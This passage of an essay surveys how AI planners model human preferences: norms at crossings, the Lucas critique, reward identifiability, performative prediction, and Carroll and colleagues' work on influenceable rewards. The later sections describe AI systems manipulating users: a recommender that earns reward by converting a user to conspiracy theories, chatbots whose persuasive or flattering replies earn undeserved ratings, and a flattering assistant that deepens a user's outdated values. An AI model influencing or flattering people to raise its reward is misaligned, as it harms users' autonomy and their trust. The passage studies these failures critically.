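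They explained custom by the cost of making decisions. A shopper who compares prices finds a good deal, which gradually goes out of date. If a search costs C, the good costs p just after a search, and the price she pays rises by a fraction δ with each later purchase, her total cost is lowest when the number of purchases between searches is about

r = √(2C / (δ × p))

With C = 5, p = 10 and δ = 0.01, r is 10. She should search once and then return to the same shop nine times. Someone who saw only those nine visits might call them a habit.

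The same reasoning predicts that older people will be less likely than young people to abandon a custom after conditions change permanently, even if their tastes are identical. Older people have more skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years to benefit from new skills.

In Stigler and Becker's model of fashion, a person's behaviour depends on what other people do, although her taste for social distinction is fixed. Her distinction is the sum of what her surroundings give her and what she adds by her own efforts. When others dress better, her surroundings give her less distinction, and she has to spend more to make up for it.

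Stigler and Becker acknowledged that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations were. Some of its limits have since become clearer. They wrote that they knew of no significant behaviour that assuming time preference had helped explain, but later research on present bias offers an explanation of why people sign up for gym classes and then don't go.

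### Norms and goals as part of the state

The third premise needs little argument, since Bicchieri's model of norms is already a utility function. A modeller can keep the function fixed by adding the pedestrian's expectations to the state, so that only the state changes when her expectations do. Crossing on red then carries a penalty of 3 if she believes that others wait and would disapprove of her crossing, and no penalty otherwise. The principles from the 2026 experiment with pedestrians and vehicles also worked as reward terms.

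The state can also include changing goals. PRISM learns a separate reward function for each of an animal's hidden goals. A modeller could combine these into one function that assigns a reward to each combination of place, action and goal. A fixed function can also represent lasting changes in taste if the state includes enough of a person's past.

With this translation, defenders can still call the utility function fixed, but they concede most of what their critics want. The planner must track what the pedestrian expects and which goal she is pursuing, and it needs a rule for how these change. A planner without them will make the same wrong forecasts whether its designers call what is missing a preference or a state.

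### Why the restrictions do the predicting

Suppose a car has recorded a woman waiting at a red light on five mornings. A utility function that rewards her for waiting every morning fits the recordings perfectly, but so does one that rewards her for waiting on the first five mornings and crossing on the sixth. The two functions give opposite forecasts for the sixth morning.

Any sensible planner would use the first function, although it fits the recordings no better than the second. The choice rests on the assumption that rewards depend on things like the light and the traffic, and not on how many mornings have passed. The forecast comes from this assumption, not from the claim that she maximises utility, which is true of both functions.

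Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward depends on a few features of the present state and that their weights stay constant. Both assumptions about people could be false. Stigler and Becker instead assumed that everyone has the same tastes and that behaviour changes because of prices, incomes and stocks of skill. They objected that theories of unstable tastes have "endless degrees of freedom", so a change of taste can explain any behaviour.

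Their objection is good, but it also applies to norms and to stocks that nobody measures. If a woman stops going to concerts, a modeller can always suppose that her musical skill has declined. Similarly, attributing every surprising crossing to the collapse of a norm and every surprising wait to a new norm explains nothing. A hidden stock or a norm helps with prediction only if the modeller can measure it separately or say in advance what will happen when it changes.

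### The red light after the norm lapses

Suppose a car has learned from recordings of a corner where people respect the red light. Pedestrians there believe a driver will yield with probability 0.9, breaking the norm lowers a pedestrian's utility by 3, and they cross on red 20% of the time. The car's model doesn't include norms, so it can explain the 20% only through pedestrians' preferences. It could infer a general dislike of crossing, a small benefit from reaching the other side, or a strong fear of collisions. The table compares these explanations with the true one.

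| Explanation of the 20% | Forecast at this corner | If the norm lapses | If the norm holds but the driver is certain to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the norm costs 3 | 20% | 83% | 73% |
| Crossing itself costs 3 | 20% | 20% | 73% |
| A safe crossing is worth 0.67, not 4 | 20% | 20% | 66% |
| A collision is worth −50, not −20 | 20% | 20% | 98% |

All four models fit the recordings equally well. But if people at the corner stop caring about the light, 83% of them will cross, while a car using any of the last three models will still predict that only 20% will.

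Retraining corrects the forecast slowly. If the car has recorded 900 decisions from before the change and 100 from after it, its new forecast will be the average crossing rate, about 26%. A planner that represents the norm can adapt faster. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that the norm has lapsed. Each person who crosses on red multiplies the odds of a lapse by 0.83/0.20, or about 4.2. After three people have crossed independently of one another, the probability of a lapse is about 80%, and the forecast that the next person will cross is 70%.

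The car's designers could instead add a feature for how many other people are crossing. This would work if the recordings included corners with different customs, because the car could learn that people cross more often where others do. The feature would still miss a change that began with what people approve of, such as when a campaign persuades residents that crossing an empty road is harmless.

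The example assumes that everyone's preference is conditional, which favours the norm-based model. In the rule-following experiment described earlier, only about three in ten participants responded steadily to what others did. If three in ten pedestrians started crossing 83% of the time and the rest still crossed 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 39%. The fixed function would be wrong by 19 percentage points, and a model that treated everyone as conditional would be wrong by 44. With these numbers, the conditional model is more accurate only if more than half the pedestrians are conditional.

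### Lucas's critique

Economists had already encountered this kind of failure in models of whole economies. These models made good short-term forecasts, and economists also used them to compare government policies. Many of the models implied that a country could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models' success in forecasting was no reason to trust them for comparing policies.

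The models he criticised have the general form

y(t + 1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y describes the economy, x includes government policy, θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, and e is random. To compare policies, an economist changes x and keeps F and θ the same. But F and θ summarise the decisions of people who are trying to anticipate the future. If a new policy changes what they expect, it also changes their decisions, and the old F and θ no longer describe them.

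One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. He used Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, an average of the income they expect now and in future, with later years counting for less:

permanent income = (1 − b) × Σ bⁱ × (income expected i years from now)

Suppose b = 0.95 and people spend 90% of their permanent income. If they get a pay rise of $1,000 a year and expect it to last, their permanent income rises by $1,000, so they spend $900 more this year. A single payment of $1,000 raises their permanent income by only 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, so they spend $45 more. A model that had learned from years of lasting pay rises would predict that a one-off tax rebate of $1,000 also raises spending by $900.

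Lucas also explained that such models could keep forecasting well because forecasters regularly adjusted their equations to correct for recent errors. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had turned this practice into a formal method in which θ drifts at random and recent data count for more. This method works well from one period to the next because people usually adapt slowly, but it can't show what a new policy would do. Similarly, a car that retrains every night will eventually learn that a norm has lapsed, but it can't predict what pedestrians would do if the city removed the traffic light.

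The Lucas critique is consistent with fixed preferences. Lucas's consumers spend the same share of permanent income throughout, and only their expectations change. A fixed utility function can therefore remain accurate after a change of policy if the modeller separated people's tastes from their expectations when fitting it. The car's second model didn't separate them, because its "distaste for crossing" summarised how people behaved while they held certain expectations.

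Economists responded by building expectations into their simulations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, for example, describes how to do this with existing models by assuming that people form expectations rationally. But Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the strategy of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent was open to the same criticism. Roughly, rational people should also allow for the chance that the government will change its policy again, so a simulation that treats each new policy as permanent misstates what they expect.

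Assuming stable preferences can help predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has recorded. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that researchers can learn hardly anything from past sales about how Danes would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead inferred consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These simulated results depend on having inferred the right preferences.

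### What behaviour cannot reveal

A strong reply from defenders of fixed utility functions is that if recordings can't distinguish a norm from a distaste for crossing, they can't show that the norm-based model is right either. Richer models also have more parts to estimate from the same behaviour.

Even the simplest models have this difficulty, as Ng and Russell recognised when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* describes the full set of possibilities for a noisy-rational person with beta = 1 who adds up rewards over many steps. Her policy π is compatible with every reward function of the form

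r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states)

where v can assign any number at all to each state. Raising v for one place adds a reward for being there and takes it away, with discounting, from the actions that lead there. The two changes cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same.

If rewards can vary over time, v can take a different value at every step. The mouse labyrinth in the earlier experiments has 127 places. Even with a perfect record of the mouse's policy, a fixed reward function would leave 127 numbers undetermined, and one that can change at each of 500 steps would leave 63,500, or 127 for each step.

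Researchers therefore need to assume something about how rewards change, for example that they switch as few times as the behaviour allows. The algorithm in *Efficient Reward Identification* starts at the end of the recording and works backwards. It extends the current stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, and begins a new stretch when none can. *Efficient Reward Identification* proves that no other explanation has fewer switches. But if a person changes her goals more often than is needed to explain her behaviour, the method could merge several of them into one.

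The problem gets worse if people also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A woman who always waits at red lights might fit any of these descriptions:

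- She wants to wait, and does what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and waits by reflex.
- She hates waiting, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

The last two explanations seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude them. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. All three explanations are only slightly longer than this minimum. A realistic account would be longer, because it would have to specify when she misjudges the traffic and by how much. Reversing both her wishes and her planning in an explanation also produces another that is about as simple.

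They prove the results about the absurd explanations for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many details like this.

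These results are a bigger problem for an assistant than for a car. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant acting on an inferred reward function can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible. But they assume the observer already knows the person's policy, and so can predict everything she does in that environment. The car needs to separate her wishes from her mistakes only to predict her behaviour after a change. For instance, adding a countdown beside the light might correct a misjudgement of the wait but would not affect a dislike of crossing.

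### What extra data can add

People understand one another's wishes to some extent, so they must make assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what is reasonable to want and do. They are unrelated to Bicchieri's normative expectations. A modeller can build in such assumptions or collect another kind of data.

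For the red light, the extra data could come from a survey. Suppose that researchers ask pedestrians at two corners how often drivers yield, how many people wait for green and how many would disapprove of crossing on red. At both corners, people put the chance of yielding at 0.9. At the first, they expect others to wait and to disapprove, and 20% of them cross. At the second, they expect neither, and 83% cross. In the noisy-rational model, the cost of breaking the norm is the difference in log-odds:

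log(0.83/0.17) − log(0.20/0.80) = 1.6 + 1.4 = 3

The recordings from the first corner could not have provided this figure. The calculation still assumes that people at the two corners are equally hurried, afraid of collisions and noisy. If the second corner is next to a railway station, some of the 3 may come from people hurrying to catch trains. Asking the same people before and after a change would be better evidence than comparing two corners.

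Information about reasons can help in a similar way. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that utility functions leave out why people value things. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A program might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she wants it only because it helps her avoid flu. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values.

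Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and that vaccination reduces her chance of catching it from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, that value falls to zero, but a program that had recorded a fixed reward of 3 for being vaccinated would still predict that she gets vaccinated. The car makes the same mistake with the expected disapproval of strangers.

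A fixed reward function can avoid the mistake by assigning the −10 to flu and including the vaccine's effect in the transition probabilities. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has tools for this. But the program can't infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic where the reward belongs. It needs prior information that people generally get vaccinated to avoid disease. He thinks people use such knowledge all the time. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the man around scorpions.

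### Models trained on behaviour alone

A planner could also use a model trained directly on behaviour, without utilities or norms. The imitation program that predicted people's moves in the simulated street better than inverse reinforcement learning did was a small example. Centaur, which appeared in 2025, is much more ambitious. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments, and presented the result as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

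Critics reject that description. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanism by which people think. It adds that the same approach could model any behavioural data, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's developers mainly compare its outputs with people's. If outputs are the only test, a system that doesn't think can score as well as one that does. The paper also denies that a resemblance between artificial neural networks and the brain solves this problem, because the two differ fundamentally.

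A car's planner doesn't need to explain how people think, so it could use Centaur's predictions even if the critics are right. Utility functions have a similar weakness, since few people deciding whether to cross a road multiply probabilities by payoffs. The criticism still matters when conditions change, because if a model reaches the same answers as people by a different process, its success in familiar experiments is weaker evidence that it will match their answers in unfamiliar ones.

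A model that can imitate any behaviour has the same problem as a utility function that can fit any history. Its training data restrict what it predicts. If it learned about red lights only from corners where people wait, nothing in the data would lead it to predict 83% when the norm lapses. Rawat and Rust make the same point about statistical models of behaviour in economics, which can predict a policy's effects if past policies varied enough.

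Language models may have one advantage, because someone could tell a model like Centaur in words that people at this corner no longer mind if others cross on red. Its training data may also describe places where nobody waits. A conventional reward function cannot use such a sentence unless its designers have included a suitable feature. Experiments would be needed to show whether the language model's forecast would then change by the right amount. The dictator games in which people received conflicting messages about what others did and what others approved of would be a good test, as long as they were not in the training data.

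Designers can combine imitation and planning. A planner could start from a model trained on behaviour, as piKL does in Diplomacy, then use utilities and measured expectations to adjust its forecasts when something changes.

### When a fixed utility function is the better choice

A fixed utility function suits route planning well. If a bridge closes, a taxi driver still wants to save time and avoid tolls, so the planner can use the new map to predict her detour. The closure affects which routes she can take, and both she and the planner can observe it.

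A fixed function is also adequate for many brief encounters with strangers. In the example of strollers and people in a hurry, modelling a second goal did not improve the forecast for a stranger's first crossing while conditions stayed the same. A car that meets each pedestrian once would have to estimate more quantities to model that goal, and its forecasts would not improve unless something visible, such as running, showed who was in a hurry.

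Lack of data is another reason to keep the simpler model. If a planner can't observe or ask about expectations, it has to guess when a norm is in force, and a wrong guess can do more harm than ignoring the norm. At the corner in the example, a planner that wrongly concluded the norm had lapsed would expect 83% of people to cross when only 20% did. A car that stopped for everyone it expected to cross would hold up traffic unnecessarily.

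Researchers often compare models by setting aside a random share of their recordings and checking how well each model predicts them. This can hide the benefit of a richer model. At the corner where people respect the light, all four models in the table would get the same score, since each predicts that 20% of people will cross. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to fit them at corners where people wait and test them at corners where people do not.

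## When people respond to the system that predicts them

The presence of automated cars can change how pedestrians behave. Suppose pedestrians in a town believe a human driver will yield with probability 0.7, so they cross 4% of the time. A company then introduces cars that stop for anyone who steps out. Once pedestrians learn this, the expected utility of crossing in front of one of these cars is 4, and with beta = 1 they cross 98% of the time. The company may have trained its planner on accurate recordings of people facing human drivers, but its cars have made those recordings out of date.

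### Cars that always give way

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) analysed such encounters as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and, for most of them, the chance that a driver is drunk or inattentive is too high. An automated car removes most of that doubt, so people can safely step out in front of it as long as it can see far enough and brake in time.

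If the car always yields, the only equilibrium left in the crossing game is the one in which the pedestrian crosses, and the passengers lose a little time at every crossing. The Register (2016) reports Millard-Ball's argument that pedestrians who don't already know the cars always yield will find out when they meet them. According to UC Santa Cruz, he expects the cars to be slow in cities as a result, which could hold back their adoption. He also thinks they could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians.

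This is a theoretical prediction, and norms could weaken the effect. Where crossing on red still carries a norm penalty of 3, the predicted chance that a person crosses in front of a car that is certain to yield is 73% instead of 98%. To make either forecast, a planner has to track what people believe about its own cars separately from what they believe about human drivers.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

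Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They represent this by letting the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of behaviour that results once people have reacted to its use. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θ*)

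A stable model is the best available predictor of the behaviour that its own use produces, so retraining it on new data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a company makes its cars more likely to yield when they forecast that more pedestrians will cross. The share of waiting pedestrians a car yields to rises linearly from 70%, when it forecasts that none will cross, to 100%, when it forecasts that all will. Pedestrians learn how often the cars yield and respond as in the crossing game.

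| Share the car forecasts will cross | How often the car yields | Share who cross once they have learned this |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 71% | 5% |
| 6% | 72% | 6% |
| 37% | 81% | 37% |
| 50% | 85% | 60% |
| 98% | 99% | 98% |

If the company starts with the 4% from its recordings and retrains repeatedly, the forecast settles at about 6%. If it starts by guessing 50%, the forecast rises to 60%, then 75%, and eventually 98%. Both end points are stable and accurate, and the pedestrians have the same utilities in each case, so the company's starting forecast determines whether they become bold or cautious.

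A forecast of 37% would also be accurate, but retraining moves the forecast away from it after the slightest error. Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model with nearly the lowest possible error. For retraining to converge in this example, behaviour has to change by less than the forecast does. Raising the forecast by one percentage point raises crossing by about 0.4 points near 6%, so errors shrink, but by about 1.7 points near 37%, so errors grow.

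Some forecasts become wrong because people respond to them. For example, a car might sound its horn whenever it forecasts a chance of crossing above 50%, on a street where 80% of people cross if they hear nothing and 20% cross if they hear a horn. If the car forecasts 80%, it sounds the horn and only 20% cross. Retrained on that result, it forecasts 20% and stays silent, and 80% cross, so retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. The designers may not mind, because they wanted to keep people off the road. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's illness so that a doctor can prevent it, which makes the prediction look wrong if the doctor succeeds.

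*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model fits behaviour better, from steering, in which the model moves behaviour towards something easier to predict or more profitable. The paper uses "performative power" to mean how much a platform can steer its participants. A company has very little of this power if it runs two cars in a town, and a lot if it runs all the traffic.

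*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes behaviour changes smoothly with the model and does not derive the change from people's utility functions. The theory therefore doesn't explain why people respond as they do. Assuming only smoothness avoids many doubtful assumptions about people, but a planner that did so would have to try a forecast and watch what happened. A planner that knew the pedestrians' payoffs and how they form beliefs could work out the last column of the table before putting a car on the road. Lucas wanted economists to model expectations before a government changed its policy for the same reason.

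### Choosing under an AI's prediction

Pedestrians react to what automated cars do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people also react to a prediction whose content they don't know. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and was otherwise empty. Before participants chose, the researchers told them that the AI had already made its prediction. Their choice could not change what was in the boxes.

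Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever Box B contains. But someone who treats her choice as evidence of the AI's prediction may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it. In a comparison condition, a random device filled the box. The AI condition involved no real prediction either, since in the first study, for example, the program always put $3 in Box B.

Naito and Shirado ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 people. The table shows the share who took only Box B, or made the equivalent choice, in the first three studies.

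| Study | Participants | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, with a picture of a robot or a random wheel | 200 | 26% | 41% | Not tested |
| Boxes, with and without an interaction beforehand | 601 | 15% | 45% without, 42% with | Not tested |
| Three imagined situations | 303 | 11% | 27% | 37% |

In one of the imagined situations, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she would attend interviews elsewhere. Some participants turned down another interview, although this could no longer affect the decision. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions, so the effect is not specific to AI. In the second study, eight exchanges with a chatbot that built a profile of the participant's personality made no measurable difference.

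Across the two studies with boxes, the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado estimate that these choices cost participants 10.7% to 42.9% of their earnings compared with people who always take both boxes, depending on what the AI predicts. The loss is roughly 7% to 30% when measured against the comparison group, because about 18% of that group also took only Box B.

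Participants' beliefs about accuracy explain only part of the effect. In the second study, participants in the AI conditions thought on average that the AI had about a 62% chance of predicting their choice correctly. If it were equally accurate for both choices, someone who treated her choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted would expect 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 from Box B alone and $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 from both boxes. She would expect more from Box B alone only if the accuracy exceeded two-thirds. People who took one box and people who took both also held similar beliefs about accuracy. Naito and Shirado conclude that participants differed in whether they connected their choice with the prediction, and participants' explanations support this.

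The fourth study repeated the choice over five rounds with 201 people, who saw the prediction and the result after each round. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did so stayed about the same. For the others, it always predicted that they would take both, and the share who took only Box B fell. In the last round, 30.6% of this second group still took only Box B, compared with 15.3% of people in the random condition of the second study.

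The AI's predictions never changed, but they matched 50.7% of choices in the first round and 59.2% in the last. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that participants started taking Box A as well because they kept finding Box B empty. The comparison with 15.3% is also imperfect because those people chose only once. A random device that left Box B empty for five rounds would have been a better control.

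The one-shot results are harder to explain away because the payoffs were identical in the AI and random conditions. A model with a fixed utility function that considers only what each choice causes would predict the same behaviour in both. A planner whose forecasts are public might therefore have to model how people reason about being predicted, though people on a street also face social pressure and physical danger, which these experiments left out.

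### When a system can change what someone wants

Neither the cars nor the boxes gave people new preferences. A system that deals with someone for months might, whether by introducing her to new things or by wearing down her objections. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has these parts:

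- **States and actions.** The actions are now the AI system's, such as which video to show.
- **Cognitive states.** Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects the person's judgement of those actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **Transition probabilities, p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).** An action can change the person as well as the situation.
- **A reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.** The same action can get different ratings from the same person at different times.

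In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to how he was.

A recommender system that adds up ratings as Bob gives them would compare these totals:

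| Number of steps | Never show a conspiracy theory | Always show one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist yields the highest total. He objects once, then rates the system highly for what it did to him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such a system can learn by trial and error that some videos lead to more clicks later, without needing an explicit theory of preference change.

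Using only Bob's final ratings is worse, because his original objection no longer counts. Converting him scores +1,000 over ten steps, and +100 even over a single step, since Bob rates the step after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge replies after reading them. A reply that persuades or flatters the reader can then earn a better rating than it deserves.

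Using only Bob's initial ratings protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every month might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to stay one.

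A person's initial ratings can also favour changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates each step at −10.

If the state includes θ, just as it can include a pedestrian's expectations, a single fixed reward function can predict Bob's reactions, but this doesn't settle what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues show that any rule for scoring Bob's whole history can be written as an ordinary fixed reward if the state includes that history, but someone still has to choose the rule.

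### Eight objectives compared

One possible remedy is to limit how far ahead the system plans. If it plans over only two steps, a system that adds up Bob's current ratings leaves him alone. But this backfires with clickbait, which gets a good rating now and lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead keeps recommending clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for this reason.

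They then compared eight objectives on a handful of small examples.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward | Each step as the person rates it at the time | It converts Bob |
| Final reward | Every step as the person rates it at the end | It converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have rated it at the start | It locks in whatever Bob wanted first |
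| Natural shifts | Ratings by the person as she would have become without the system | It pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained current reward | Current ratings, without altering how the person would have changed anyway | It rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers may choose the wrong version |
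| ParetoUD | A policy that no version of the person rates below doing nothing | It often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, also requires that no other permitted policy be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Bob, the only policy that satisfies ParetoUD is to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either rewards questionable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be much use.

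Another of their examples shows why a better formula is unlikely to solve the problem. Diana is lying on the sofa looking at her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is full of energy, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, but their reasons have to come from outside the model.

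The examples are deliberately simple, and the analysis assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Real systems would have to learn this from data, and better data might make matters worse. A planner that wrongly modelled Bob's tastes as fixed would predict a reward of −100 for every conspiracy theory and never show him one. If its designers corrected the prediction but not the objective, it would learn that converting him earns more reward.

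### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a more general answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). As Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) summarise it in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and anticipated future selves value. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. In its simplest form, the value of an option is

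V = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + …

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the utilities that the different selves assign to the option, and the weights w add up to 1.

In Bob's case, with weight w on his original self and 1 − w on the conspiracy theorist, each step of leaving him alone is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each conspiracy theory is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving him alone is worth more if w is above about 0.65, but with equal weights the system would convert him. The proposal therefore doesn't determine what the system should do until someone sets the weights, and it is odd to give any weight to a future self who will exist only if the system creates him.

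A deeper objection is that the sum needs a common scale for different selves. Doubling all the conspiracy theorist's ratings would not change his preferences, but the original Bob would then need about 78% of the weight to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense, even between two times in one life. They also describe how the selves could bid against each other. If the original Bob could raise his objection enough to outweigh all the later approval, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

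A defender could answer that people do compare their present and future selves, for instance when they save for old age, and that rough weights are better than ignoring every self but one. This is more convincing when a person weighs her own future than when a company does it for her. Instead of choosing among preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Such a standard could distinguish the trainer from the conspiracy theories, but only if those people could agree on it.

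### An assistant that lags behind its user

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked what would happen to a whole society if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned their values while social norms kept changing. Their answer comes from mathematical analysis and computer simulation, without data from people. They represent a user's values as a list of numbers, V, and the values that would suit current social conditions as another list, E. At each step, four influences move the user's values:

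change in V = exploration + w_soc × (N − V) + α × (M − V) + w_learn × (E − V)

- **Exploration** is a small random change.
- **Social influence** pulls the user towards N, the average of her neighbours' values.
- **AI influence** pulls her towards M, the assistant's model of her values. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although in the equation it measures how strongly the assistant influences her.
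- **Learning** pulls her towards E, as experience teaches her which values work under current conditions.

The assistant updates its model by mixing the old version with what it sees now:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

With a λ of 0.1, each update to the model M gives 90% weight to the old model and 10% to the user's current state. M is therefore a running average that mostly reflects her past states, and the assistant steers her back towards that average.

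The equations can be solved exactly for one user with no neighbours or random exploration. If conditions change at a steady pace, she eventually lags behind them by (α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) steps. The table uses the default w_learn of 0.05 and also shows how long she would take, under the same equations, to close half the gap after a single sudden change.

| AI influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind steady change | Steps to close half of a sudden gap |
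|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

Value lock-in, in which people stay attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances, is therefore most severe when the assistant has a strong influence, updates its model slowly, and serves someone who learns little from her own experience. The simulations, which usually had 1,000 users with each user's values represented by 60 numbers, showed the same pattern. After sudden changes, recovery times rose sharply when α was above about 0.25 and λ was below about 0.1. In one run, users with an α of 0.5 still held badly outdated values 120 steps after a large shock. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but in the single-user equations a user's values always catch up eventually if conditions stop changing, so lock-in is permanent there only if conditions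 keep changing.

The user may not notice that she and the assistant are both falling behind, because its model trails her by only 1/λ steps (10 steps when λ is 0.1), however strongly it influences her. In the simulations, people rely on an assistant that seems to share their values, so she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters her and hides the remaining difference would make the trap harder to escape.

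Norms also depend on the people who follow them. In an extended version of the model, social conditions partly follow the average user's values, so users whose values change slowly also slow the norms. If conditions respond to people as fast as people learn from conditions, change proceeds at 50% of the pace set from outside when there is no AI influence, 33% when α equals λ, and 14% when α is five times λ. The equations for values are linear, so they cannot produce tipping points, where a committed minority suddenly overturns a convention.

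The main result, that more AI influence always leaves users worse adapted, follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, the assistant's only effect on a user's values is to pull them towards the past, and any movement towards current conditions counts as an improvement. If the assistant told its user about changing conditions, it would add to her learning, and more influence could leave her better adapted. Experiments show that AI can move people forwards as well as back. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. But Tomašev and colleagues did not fit α to this or any other measurement.

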